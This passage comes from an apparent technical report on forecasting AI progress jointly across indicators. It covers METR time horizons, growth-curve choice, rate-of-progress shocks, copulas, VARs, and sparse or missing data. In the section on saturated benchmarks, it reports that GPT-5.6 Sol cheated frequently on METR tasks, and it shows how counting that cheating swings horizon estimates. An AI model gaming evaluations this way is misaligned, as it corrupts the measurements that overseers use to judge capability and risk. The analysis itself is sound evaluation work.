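Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared the direct route with a two-step one that first predicts an intermediate measure of capability. In the direct route, the score is σ(ax + b), where x is either the release date or the logarithm of training compute. The two-step route uses two equations:

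- z = cx + d, fitted to frontier models only
- score = σ(ez + f), fitted to all models

Here z is the intermediate measure. One candidate was PC-1, the weighted combination of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models. The other was the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. Both were nearly linear in date and in log compute, with an R² above 0.91. These correlations are driven by the trend, so they are useful for extrapolating but don't provide information about shared errors.

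The backtest used 38 models and six benchmarks. Pimpale and colleagues divided the models into four groups by release date, fitted the equations to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted them to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. The table gives the root-mean-square error for frontier models, in percentage points.

| Route | From training compute | From release date |
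|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Each group contains only a few frontier models, so small differences in the table may be noise. Release date does not itself affect a model's score, but for frontier models it seems to summarize growth in compute and improvements in methods reasonably well. It is a poor predictor for models in general. When Pimpale and colleagues predicted the scores of all models, date had an error of 14.6 points, compared with 10.2 for compute, 8.0 for Elo and 6.8 for PC-1.

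Substituting the first equation into the second gives score = σ(ecx + ed + f), which has the same form as the direct route's equation, so both routes produce the same kind of curve. Any advantage of the two-step route must come from the data, because the shape of each benchmark's curve in the second equation can be estimated from weak models as well as strong ones.

Pimpale and colleagues predicted Elo from date and then benchmark score from Elo, because most frontier models had an Elo rating but lacked some benchmark results. They made separate forecasts for a simple agent set-up and for the best published set-ups. The choice of set-up already made a large difference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems, with the simple set-up and 62.2% with the best published one.

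| Benchmark | January 2026, simple set-up | January 2026, best set-up |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | 0.73, with an estimated maximum of 1.67 | No forecast |

Anthropic reported 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, which was about the best result any developer had announced by the forecast date. The forecast of 87% was six points too high, which is less than the typical error in the backtest. The overestimate is a little surprising, because Pimpale and colleagues made no allowance for growing use of computation during tests and had warned that their forecasts might be too low as a result. One possible reason for the overestimate is that they assumed a ceiling of 100%. If 5% of the problems were impossible to pass, a curve that otherwise gave 87% would give about 83%.

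The two-step route can also make the forecast joint, as the one-factor model does, but with the error in the first equation as the shared factor. If this error accounts for 60% of each benchmark's error variance on the logit scale and the rest is independent, the forecast errors of any two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.6. This is a better basis for the copula's correlation than a table of past scores, although it still depends on the chosen curve.

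### The choice of growth curve

That choice has a large effect on forecasts of time horizons. METR originally estimated that they double every seven months. *METR Time Horizons* describes a later estimate of about 3.5 months, based on newer systems, and considers a return to seven months by the end of 2026. If the horizon starts at five hours, two years of growth brings it to about 54 hours at the slower rate and about 580 hours at the faster one.

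These are all exponential trends, or pieces of them. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis from early 2026, tried other shapes. It fits an IRT model in which a task's difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time people need, plus a random term, because tasks of the same length are not equally hard. The best AI's ability over time follows one of four curves. All four fit METR's data about equally well but lead to very different dates.

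| Growth of ability | 50% horizon reaches one month | 50% horizon reaches 125 years | 95% interval for 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never | – |

Linear growth in ability means the horizon grows exponentially, doubling every 4.3 months. The 125-year level comes from the AI Futures Project's work on when AI could fully automate coding.

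The means for the linear and quadratic curves are 31 months apart, slightly more than the width of the linear curve's 95% interval. If a forecaster gives the two curves equal weight and treats their intervals as roughly normal, the choice of curve accounts for almost three quarters of the variance in the 125-year date and nearly 60% of the variance in the one-month date. An interval from a single curve therefore leaves out most of the uncertainty.

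More data from the same period would not help much. The reanalysis also included a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, and the data hardly moved the estimate of that date from the prior. Older data might help a little. A METR researcher commented that with results going back to GPT-2 in 2019, the linear curve and a slightly accelerating power law would probably fit best. The author then added all of METR's systems and found that the curves still fitted about equally well, though a visible change of pace in 2024 is hard to fit with any smooth curve. METR's original chart ends with Claude Mythos in May 2026, and few of its longest tasks have measured human times, so it provides little evidence from later systems.

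The definition of the horizon affects the dates less than the choice of curve does, but more than the reanalysis claims. An 80% horizon can be the task length at which a system has an 80% chance of success on a task of average difficulty for that length, or on a random task of that length. The second horizon is much shorter, because a few very hard tasks pull the average success rate down. The reanalysis says this choice shifts the dates by no more than about a year, but in its own results the 125-year date moves by 10 months with the quadratic curve and by 20 months with the linear one. The size of the gap between the two horizons is also disputed. For what was probably Claude Opus 4.5, the reanalysis gives an 80% horizon of about 5 minutes for a random task, while METR gives 42 minutes. A statistician who works with METR reported that his Bayesian model, which also averages over random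 tasks, gave about twice METR's figures for recent leading systems. He suspected that the reanalysis had treated errors in the estimated human times as real differences in difficulty.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questioned the time scale instead. METR's method assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this straight line with a flexible curve f:

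ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × f(log₂ t)

Here p is an AI's chance of success on a task that takes people t minutes, α is its ability, and β and f are the same for every AI. With 228 tasks and 26 AIs, f was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. A fuller version adds random differences in difficulty between tasks and between families of tasks, and allows repeated attempts at the same task to succeed or fail together. The estimates predicted held-out results better than METR's method did.

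If Nguyen and Fithian are right, moving from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 takes a much smaller gain in ability than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Steady growth in ability could then look like a change of pace. Suppose each doubling takes six months outside the flat stretch and 1.5 months within it. The horizon would go from 2 minutes to 30 in about six months instead of 23, and progress would then appear to slow. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend, and they use release dates only for plotting. But anyone who fits a growth curve to the horizons should check whether a bend in the curve comes from the time scale.

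In a joint forecast, it matters whether all the indicators follow the same curve. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several candidate curves to each of four capability measures and tested how well they predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI links to reasoning models. That suggests drawing one curve for general capability in each simulated future and letting most indicators follow it, with some chance that any one of them does not. Drawing a separate curve for each indicator would produce many futures in which one indicator rises very rapidly while a closely related one levels off.

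### Evidence that the rate has changed

The best recent evidence about the rate of progress comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR studied the company from 12 August to 29 October, using about 15 interviews and internal data on training, compute and unreleased models. It reported a doubled rate of progress, measured by performance on well-specified tasks.

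Two ranges accompany this conclusion. The first is a judgement by METR, which writes that it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. thezvi quotes this passage but calls the range a confidence interval in his summary. The second is a statistical estimate from AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which has grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If that rate continued for two years, Anthropic would make as much progress as it would have in 3 to 5.6 years at the earlier rate.

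Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) relays several reasons for caution. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, in which case part of the doubling is a return to normal. But further automation of research could speed progress up again. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the study.

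Outsiders cannot check much of the argument because Anthropic redacted evidence for it, and METR states that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Anthropic justified the redactions by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. Forecasters should probably treat the doubling as the opinion of well-informed evaluators, supported by one public index. They should not use the staff surveys as a substitute. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees using the most capable internal model estimated on average that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. METR considered these answers very weak evidence, partly because faster individuals do not make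 the whole company equally fast.

Part of the acceleration is visible only in unreleased models. An earlier estimate in the documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 was 1.7 times the old rate, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer internal models. thezvi adds that someone looking only at public models could still describe the data as a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise unchanged growth. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published two weeks later, reports that METR's tests of public models also point to fast progress, and warns that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

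A single jump worth one year of progress puts every later forecast one year ahead. If the rate of progress doubles instead, the forecast is one year ahead after one year and four years ahead after four.

### The rate as a shared shock

A simple way to include a possible change of rate is to multiply every growth rate by the same uncertain number A. The old rate corresponds to A = 1:

Xⱼ(h) = Xⱼ(0) + A × gⱼ × h + Dⱼ(h)

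Suppose three indicators each rise by one unit a year at the old rate, and the forecaster gives equal chances to A = 1 and A = 2. The deviations are independent and accumulate from year to year. Their standard deviation after h years is 0.5 × √h. The uncertainty about A adds a shared variance of 0.25 × h² to each forecast, and the deviations add a separate variance of 0.25 × h. The correlation between any two forecast errors is therefore h/(h + 1).

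| Years ahead | Correlation of forecast errors | All three above their medians | The same, from a Gaussian copula with this correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 18% | 17% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 30% | 25% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 39% | 30% |
| 4 | 0.80 | 47% | 35% |

The correlation between the indicators rises with the length of the forecast, even though nothing about the indicators changes, because surprises come mostly from their separate deviations in the short term and mostly from their shared rate in the long term. A three-month forecast and a four-year forecast therefore need different correlation matrices.

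The last two columns also differ because the shock doubles the rate for every indicator or for none. A Gaussian copula with the same pairwise correlations understates how often the doubling affects all three at once. As with the shared failures that Chen found, it is better to simulate the shock explicitly.

Some indicators should respond more strongly to A than others. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic, and it attributes most of the recent speed-up to the use of AI in research. This kind of acceleration raises benchmark scores without directly raising training compute, so it weakens the correlation between errors in the two forecasts. Suppose that in the two-year forecast, half of the pass rate's separate variance comes from errors in the compute forecast. If the rate of progress were known, the correlation between the errors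 for compute and the pass rate would be √(0.25/0.5), or 0.71. With the rate of progress uncertain, it is √(0.25/1.5), or 0.41. If a developer turns out to have used more compute than expected, the forecast for the pass rate should therefore change by less than the older data suggest. Ratings of physical abilities might also respond only weakly to A, since METR's evidence covers well-specified tasks.

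A forecaster can use the same model to work out how quickly to recognise a new rate. If the pass rate has risen by two units after one year, that is the expected rise under the doubled rate and two standard deviations above the expected rise under the old one. The probability of the doubled rate increases from 50% to 88%, and expected growth in each of the other indicators increases from 1.5 to 1.88 units a year. This calculation leaves out the possibility of a single jump. A forecaster who includes it would revise later growth by less, and would need at least one more observation to distinguish a jump from a doubled rate.

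The shock can also slow everything down. During METR's study, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. If developers followed that advice, many indicators would fall behind their forecasts together, so A should have some probability of being below 1. Delayed releases would have a similar effect on published scores even if research continued at full speed, because unreleased models have no public benchmark results.

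The width of the distribution of A is a matter of judgement, but recent experience is a reason not to make it narrow. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

### Dependence between dates

So far each forecast has concerned a single date. Many practical questions involve several dates, such as how long a government will have between one threshold and the next. To answer these, a forecaster needs to know how different indicators depend on each other and how each indicator's values on successive dates do.

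If a program draws the value for each date independently, the indicator falls too often. In the two-rate example, it would fall between the end of year one and the end of year two in 16% of simulated futures, compared with only 1% if each future keeps its own value of A and carries its deviations forward. For an indicator that can never fall, such as the best score so far on a fixed benchmark, the program should also keep the highest value reached up to each date.

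Economists have the same problem when they issue separate forecasts for each coming month or quarter. Mogliani and Odendahl (2025), in *Density Forecast Transformations*, a working paper of the Banque de France, begin with a variable that fluctuates around a fixed level and carries over a share ρ of its deviation from one period to the next. The forecast errors for h periods ahead and for h − k periods ahead then have a correlation of

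ρ^k × √((1 − ρ^(2(h − k))) / (1 − ρ^(2h)))

For one and two periods ahead, this gives 0.51 when ρ is 0.6 and 0.67 when ρ is 0.9. The figure is 0.87 in the two-rate example, because an error about the rate affects both dates.

Ignoring this dependence makes sums and averages over several periods look too certain. With ρ = 0.6, the true standard deviation of a twelve-month total is 1.8 times what a forecaster would calculate by treating the monthly errors as independent. In Mogliani and Odendahl's calculation, accounting for the dependence improves accuracy by about 7% across the whole forecast distribution and by about 15% to 18% in the tails.

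Their method does not require the forecaster to know ρ or to replace the existing forecasts. It has three steps:

1. For each past forecast, record the percentile at which the outcome fell, separately for every length of forecast.
2. Calculate the rank correlations between these percentiles, for example between those of the one-year and two-year forecasts.
3. Use the correlations in a Gaussian copula that joins the current forecasts for all future dates.

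This procedure did better than assuming independence in applications to US inflation and GDP growth, and in most of a large set of forecasts for randomly chosen economic variables. AI forecasters could use it too, but few have kept the necessary records. Someone who had issued one-year and two-year forecasts every year since 2021 would by now have at most four starting dates for which both outcomes are known. Until longer records exist, forecasters have to take the dependence between dates from a model of growth, like the one with the uncertain rate.

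Forecasts of whole paths through time can lead to conclusions that forecasts for single dates hide. Suppose the pass rate has a threshold two units above its current level, and the rating has one three units above its current level. If we ignore the separate deviations, at the old rate the pass rate crosses its threshold after two years and the rating crosses its own a year later. At the doubled rate, the first crossing comes after one year and the second six months later. An agency that used the first crossing as a warning of the second would therefore have less time to act when the warning came early.

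### Carrying several indicators forward together

*Vine Copula VAR*, a paper from October 2026, combines dependence across dates with dependence across variables. Ng and Tao (2026), in *Vine Copula VAR*, use a vector autoregression (VAR), a set of equations that predict every variable from the recent values of all of them. With one lag, and with the average levels left out, the VAR for two indicators is

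- X₁(t + 1) = a₁₁ × X₁(t) + a₁₂ × X₂(t) + s₁ × Z₁
- X₂(t + 1) = a₂₁ × X₁(t) + a₂₂ × X₂(t) + s₂ × Z₂

The coefficients a determine how values at one date affect the forecast for the next. Z₁ and Z₂ are the surprises at the new date, s₁ and s₂ are their sizes, and a vine copula models the dependence between the surprises. If a₂₁ is positive, an unexpected rise in the first indicator raises the next period's forecast for the second indicator. This could be useful for forecasting AI progress if, for example, expert ratings follow benchmark scores with a delay.

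This separation prevents the copula from counting movements that the forecaster already expected. A rise in two benchmarks is strong evidence about the dependence between surprises if everyone expected stagnation, but it is no evidence if everyone had predicted the rise. Ng and Tao therefore record each outcome's percentile in the forecast made just before it arrived, and they keep that percentile even after improving the forecasting equations. Recalculating all past surprises with the latest equations was usually slightly more accurate in their simulations, but keeping the original percentiles preserves a record of what the forecaster expected at the time.

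A copula does not always help, as their test on real data shows. They forecast the chance that US employment and industrial production would both contract, at 231 monthly dates. Before 2020, a system with 14 variables had a Brier score of 0.0446, compared with 0.0495 for one with three variables, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. But a version that treated the surprises as independent did better than the 14-variable copula in both periods they tested, plausibly because the employment and production forecasts already used the same recent data and so shared much of the relevant information without the copula.

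AI indicators violate two assumptions of the VAR. It assumes that variables fluctuate around stable levels, so a forecaster would have to use deviations from trend or yearly gains instead of the indicators themselves. It also assumes fixed coefficients, so a lasting change in the rate of progress would appear as a long series of forecast errors in the same direction. The forecaster has to include the uncertain rate A separately, then use the VAR to describe the remaining deviations.

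The model also has many parameters to estimate from little data. With five indicators and one lag, a VAR with average levels has 30 coefficients, and a full vine adds at least 10 parameters for the dependence between surprises. Five years of quarterly data would provide 100 values if none were missing. A forecaster could reduce the 30 coefficients to 10 by letting each deviation depend only on its own previous value. The forecaster could then no longer detect that one indicator leads another, but any such lead would be hard to distinguish from noise with so little data.

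## How far can the estimates be trusted when recent systems have little data?

Costa set out to forecast AI milestones from training compute and capability scores. The public data were too sparse to do this without strong extra assumptions, so Costa published an audit of the data instead. The audit is a single-author preprint with evidence up to 12 August 2026. Its 62 systems are a curated sample that omits at least four known releases, so the counts describe only this sample. They still give a good idea of how much a forecaster would have to assume.

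### Which measurements overlap

Costa's counts imply the following split between open-weight systems, whose parameters anyone can download, and closed ones.

| Measurements available | Open-weight systems | Closed systems |
|---|---|---|
| Compute estimate only | 35 | 1 |
| METR horizon only | 0 | 19 |
| Both | 0 | 7 |
| Total | 35 | 27 |

Every system has a compute estimate or a horizon, but only seven have both. If gaps in the compute data were unrelated to gaps in the horizon data, about 18 systems would have both. A forecaster who looked at the 43 compute estimates and 26 horizons separately could easily miss how little they overlap.

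The measurements also come from few sources. Of the 71 quantitative events that Costa counted, such as benchmark results and field experiments, 52 (73%) come from METR's second task suite, Time Horizon 1.1. Counting a 50% and an 80% horizon for each of the 26 systems would give the same number. METR warns that these two horizons are not fully independent estimates, because both come from the same two-parameter curve.

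Measurements from one programme can share errors. If the errors of n measurements have a pairwise correlation of ρ, their average is as precise as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent measurements. With 52 measurements and a correlation of 0.1, that is about 8.5 independent measurements.

Some shared errors are harmless for a joint forecast. If METR's human times were all too long by the same factor, the correlation between horizons and compute would stay the same. Errors that affect only the long tasks are worse, because they mostly change the horizons of the strongest systems. Most of METR's longer tasks have estimated rather than measured human times, and METR acknowledges that a systematic error in those estimates could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

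Academic papers add little data on the newest systems. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) compared the models tested in 12,668 papers with the best public model at the time of testing. The median gap was 10.45 ECI points, or about two doublings of the time horizon, and it has grown by about four points a year. Its size is uncertain because most papers do not state when the tests were run. Among 746 papers that did, the median gap was 3.52 points.

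### Why the gaps are not random

Hoff's algorithm assumes that entries are missing at random. Costa considers this unlikely for compute, because disclosure depends on the developer, the release date and whether the system is closed. A statistical model could include all three, so they alone would not break the assumption. It fails if developers also consider the compute figure itself when deciding whether to disclose it. Nobody can check this from the published data, because that would require the missing figures.

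Even if the gaps in the compute data were random, the sample contains no compute estimate for any closed release from 2026, so any figure for those systems would be an extrapolation from older or open-weight ones. Developers also seem to be disclosing less. Gringras and Salahshoor cite a fall in the average Foundation Model Transparency Index score from 58 to 40 over the index's past two releases.

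To illustrate how large the error can be, suppose that log compute and log horizon have a correlation of 0.8 across a large set of systems. Horizons are known for every system, but developers publish compute only when it is below the median. Among the systems with both measurements, the correlation is 0.63, because half of the range of compute is missing. A normal model that treats the gaps as random uses the horizons of the other systems to correct part of this error, and estimates 0.72.

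The model does much worse at filling in missing compute values. For a system with undisclosed compute and a horizon one standard deviation above average, it predicts average compute, but the true mean for such systems is 0.9 standard deviations higher. If a standard deviation is a factor of ten, as it could be in a dataset covering several years, the prediction is too low by a factor of eight. Adding more systems with the same pattern of disclosure would reduce the uncertainty in the estimate without correcting this error.

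Some horizons are missing or late for other reasons. METR says on its tracker that its capacity is limited, so it may measure systems late or skip some releases. If it prioritizes systems it expects to do well, the missing horizons will tend to be shorter than a model based on the measured ones would predict.

### What seven systems can establish

Suppose that seven independent systems show a correlation of 0.9 between two indicators. Fisher's method gives a confidence interval by converting the correlation r to a scale on which its error is roughly normal:

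z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), with standard error 1/√(n − 3)

If seven systems give a correlation of 0.9, the 95% interval runs from 0.46 to 0.99. This comes from Fisher's transformation, which converts 0.9 to a z of 1.47 with a standard error of 0.5. The interval for z is therefore 0.49 to 2.45, which is then converted back to correlations. Narrowing the interval to between 0.85 and 0.93 would take about 86 systems.

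The interval assumes that the systems are independent, but Costa points out that his seven systems cluster in time and do not come from a designed sample of developers and architectures. If they contained only as much information as five independent systems, the interval would be 0.09 to 0.99.

The shared upward trend could also account for most of a correlation of 0.9, and a forecast for a fixed date has to exclude that trend. If the correlation falls to 0.5 after adjusting for release date, a forecaster could not rule out a negative correlation between the two forecast errors. The adjustment uses up one more observation, so the standard error of z becomes 1/√3 and the interval runs from −0.52 to 0.93.

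Seven systems are far too few to determine the type of copula. Copulas with different tails differ mainly in how often extreme values occur together, but there is a 7% chance that any of seven systems is in the top 1% for compute, and on average less than one would be in the top 10%. In the earlier comparison of copulas with the same Kendall's tau, a system in the top 10% for compute had a 39% chance of a top-10% pass rate under the Gaussian copula and a 53% chance under the Gumbel. A forecaster would need about 100 systems in the top 10% for compute, and so about 1,000 systems altogether, to distinguish these two rates reliably by counting.

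Using every observation, not just the extreme ones, is more efficient but does not solve the problem of having so little data. If a copula only just meets Pan and Joe's threshold for a poor fit, the data on seven systems would typically be only 7% more probable under the true copula than under the poor one. If the misfit were ten times as large, they would be about twice as probable. A forecaster who finds that a t copula fits seven systems best has therefore learned almost nothing about the tails.

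### Indicators that nobody has measured together

When no system has both of two measurements, such as compute and a time horizon, a third indicator can still limit their possible correlation. Let r₁₃ and r₂₃ be the correlations of the first two indicators with the third. Their own correlation must then lie between

r₁₃r₂₃ − √((1 − r₁₃²)(1 − r₂₃²)) and r₁₃r₂₃ + √((1 − r₁₃²)(1 − r₂₃²))

If two indicators each have a correlation of 0.8 with a third, their correlation with each other can be anywhere from 0.28 to 1 (0.64 ± 0.36). On a standardised scale, each of the two equals 0.8 times the third plus 0.6 times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the third. The correlation between the two is 1 if their remainders are identical, 0.64 if the remainders are uncorrelated, and 0.28 if they are opposite.

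More data of the same kind would make the two estimates of 0.8 more precise but would not narrow this range. Those estimates are also uncertain. A correlation of 0.8 from 35 systems has an interval of 0.64 to 0.89, and if both true values were at the lower end, the unknown correlation could be anywhere from −0.19 to 1.

| Correlation of both indicators with the third | Possible range for the unknown correlation | One-factor estimate |
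|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.50 to 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.28 to 1 | 0.64 |
| 0.95 | 0.81 to 1 | 0.90 |

The one-factor estimate assumes that the third indicator measures the shared factor perfectly and that the remainders are unrelated. The second assumption may be wrong for compute and time horizons. Performance on long tasks might depend on extensive reinforcement learning, which also uses compute but has less effect on short benchmark questions. The remainders would then be positively correlated, and the estimate of 0.64 would be too low.

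Using several connecting benchmarks can give a narrower range than using one. If the same combination of benchmark scores explained 90% of the variance in both compute and horizons, the correlation between compute and horizons would be between 0.8 and 1. This still assumes that the relations are the same for open-weight and closed systems, which is doubtful if many open-weight systems are distilled from larger models.

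### When the measuring instrument changes

Long series of AI measurements usually span several versions of a benchmark. In January, METR (2026) moved from its first task suite to Time Horizon 1.1, which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. METR also changed its evaluation software. It re-estimated horizons for only 14 of the 33 models with old estimates.

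Costa compared seven systems measured on both suites by fitting a straight line:

log₂(new horizon) = α + 1.206 × log₂(old horizon)

A slope of 1 would mean the new suite multiplied every horizon by the same factor. The slope is 1.206, so if one system's horizon was ten times as long as another's on the old suite, it is about 16 times as long on the new suite, according to the fitted line. The 95% interval for the slope is 1.021 to 1.390, and leaving out one system at a time gives slopes from 1.126 to 1.275. The fit also does not account for error in the old horizons, which usually makes a slope too low.

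If this slope is right, a trend that doubles every seven months on the old suite doubles every 5.8 months on the new one, with no change in the systems. *METR Time Horizons* describes a doubling time of 3.5 months, so most of the drop from seven months must come from faster progress in newer systems. But a forecaster who joined old estimates for early systems to new estimates for later ones would mistake some of the effect of changing suites for acceleration. METR found that the new estimates generally lie within the old confidence intervals. This is compatible with Costa's result, because the intervals are wide enough that the new estimates could be systematically stretched and still fall within them.

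Ranks are less affected by this problem if every system has a score on the same version, because a slope other than 1 doesn't change the order of the systems. The same is true of the copula between horizons and another indicator, which depends on ranks. If the dataset mixes versions, such a slope can change the order, and it also changes the growth rate that a forecaster projects forward.

Costa's second comparison is between MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. Across the six systems that took both tests, the slope is 0.98 on the logit scale, 1.31 on the original percentage scale and 1.98 on a logarithmic scale. Whether MMLU-Pro widens the differences between systems therefore depends on the scale. Logits suit percentages better than logarithms do, but the two tests may still measure different abilities, because MMLU-Pro has different questions,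 requires more demanding reasoning and offers a different set of answer options.

Each comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the slope is about 25% away from 1. To detect a 10% difference with the same noise and spread of scores, evaluators would need 31 shared systems for METR's suites and 23 for the MMLU tests. They would need fewer if they chose systems with a wider range of scores.

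### When a system outgrows the tasks

A benchmark stops giving useful measurements when a system can complete nearly all of its tasks. METR reached this point with GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, and the model's frequent cheating made the problem worse.

| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
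| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | – |

The first and last values differ by a factor of at least 24, which is about a year and a half of progress if horizons double every four months. Discarding the attempts was not neutral, because it removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three values robust.

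Rank-based methods have this problem too. METR estimates 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, so GPT-5.6 Sol would rank below it at 11.3 hours but above it at 71 or 270 hours. One scoring decision can therefore move the newest system from the top of the ranking, which in a sample of seven would noticeably change the correlation with any other indicator.

METR judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. That was a reasonable way to assess risk, but if a forecaster used this judgement to pick one of the three horizons, the result would not be evidence that horizons and benchmark scores agree.

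Estimates near the limit were already fragile before GPT-5.6 Sol. In a note from March, METR tested how its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 responded to different choices:

- Treating every task shorter than 15 minutes as solved reduced the horizon from 12 hours to 9, even though the model's record had improved.
- Leaving out the public tasks reduced it by 40%, almost entirely because of a handful of research-engineering tasks on which the model did well.
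- Correcting for errors in the human times reduced it by 25% to 40% on average, but with so much uncertainty that METR advises against relying on these figures.

The first result follows from the shape of METR's curve. A few failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve fall more gradually, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length. The suite had no tasks longer than 30 hours to correct this. It had plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than the horizons of earlier systems, so these choices affected their estimates much less.

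The warnings also apply to systems that do not cheat. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with this suite, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* describes even the expanded version as nearly saturated. METR's longer tasks from November should raise the limit, but they also change the instrument again, so the new results need to be linked to the old ones.

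In a joint model, it is better to enter such a measurement as a range than as a single number. Hoff's method can do this if the forecaster requires the system's latent value to exceed those of systems with clearly shorter horizons and sets no upper limit. Recording every high result as 16 hours would make progress seem to stop at that level. Dropping those results would remove the most capable systems and weaken the observed correlations.

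### Few models and many questions

Latent-capability models have their own small-sample problem. Item response theory (IRT) comes from human testing, where thousands of people may answer a few dozen questions, but AI benchmarks often have far more questions than systems tested. For example, the Stanford AIMS Lab lists a WebArena dataset with 14 agents and 812 web-navigation tasks.

Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) studied the consequences by simulation in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* They took question characteristics and capability distributions from six widely used benchmarks and generated artificial results under three common IRT models. They knew the true values, so they could check how well four estimation methods recovered them. The two long-established methods were marginal maximum likelihood, which averages over the possible abilities of each test-taker,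 and Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of simulation methods that includes Gibbs sampling. The other two were variational inference, which replaces the exact posterior with a simpler approximation, and a neural network.

Across 18,000 simulated conditions, the classical methods sometimes required too much computation to run on large benchmarks. The methods that could handle large benchmarks sometimes ranked models and estimated question characteristics unreliably when there were few AI models or when their capabilities were not normally distributed. Both problems are common in AI data, where capabilities can cluster because developers release similar models at similar times.

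These simulations are a lenient test in one respect, because the artificial data came from IRT models. Real results can break the assumptions of IRT, for instance when test questions leak into training data.

Slopes are especially hard to estimate from small samples. With ten AI models, every model above some level of ability may happen to solve a question while every model below it fails, which makes the best-fitting slope infinite. *CalibratedRubric* (2026) describes jointly estimating abilities, difficulties and slopes from roughly ten systems as poorly conditioned, meaning that small changes in the data can cause large changes in the estimates.

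Querying the same model repeatedly can reduce noise in its answers, but it doesn't replace testing more models because it adds no independent test-takers (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026). *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* proposes getting more information from each model by using the probability it gives to the correct answer, where available, instead of only whether it answered correctly. In simulations, adding models with these probabilities improved the question estimates more than adding models with right-or-wrong results. Adding the noisier right-or-wrong results to an already precise set of probabilities could even increase the error, because the method weighted all observations equally. However, some closed models don't reveal probabilities, and reasoning models work through intermediate steps before answering, so the method helps least with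 the frontier systems that have the least data.

Choosing models carefully can help more than just adding more of them. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) uses only 12 models, but takes them from different parts of the capability range and runs each up to 32 times per question. Its diagnostics suggest that this is enough for stable estimates of difficulty. This is consistent with the warning about ten systems, because a spread of abilities and repeated runs make infinite slope estimates less likely, and difficulty is easier to estimate than slope.

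The ECI is in a somewhat better position because it treats each benchmark as one question and so has far more AI models than questions. Most models, however, have scores on only a few benchmarks. IRT may still be the best option for such data. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) found that IRT recovered the true ranking better than simple averages when results were sparse and which results were missing depended on difficulty. Outside language tasks, though, this evidence comes from artificial data that satisfied IRT's assumptions.

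### Remedies and their costs

A Bayesian prior can pull extreme correlations towards more moderate values. Suppose that a forecaster's prior for the correlation is centred on 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.4 on Fisher's scale. Combining it with the observed 0.9 from seven systems gives an estimate of 0.72 and a 95% interval of 0.29 to 0.91. The prior has more influence than the data because it carries about as much information as nine systems. If the same prior were centred on 0, the estimate would be 0.52. The calculation is easy, but forecasters should publish the results for more than one prior.

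Some shrinkage is almost unavoidable when estimating a whole table of correlations. With seven systems and ten indicators, the raw correlation matrix implies that certain combinations of indicators never vary, so the forecast would treat them as perfectly predictable. Shrinking every correlation by the same factor, such as multiplying each by 0.7, removes these false certainties and keeps the correlations compatible with each other, but it also weakens the correlations that were right.

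Models with few factors need less data, but they give a precise estimate even when the data allow a wide range, as with the 0.64 in the earlier example. Adding factors relaxes the assumption that a few are enough, but soon requires other assumptions. The four-axis model, for example, needed two assumptions about ordering to fit a table that was 6% full.

A forecaster can also model disclosure explicitly. A simple version is

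ln(P(published) / P(not published)) = a − b × log₂(C)

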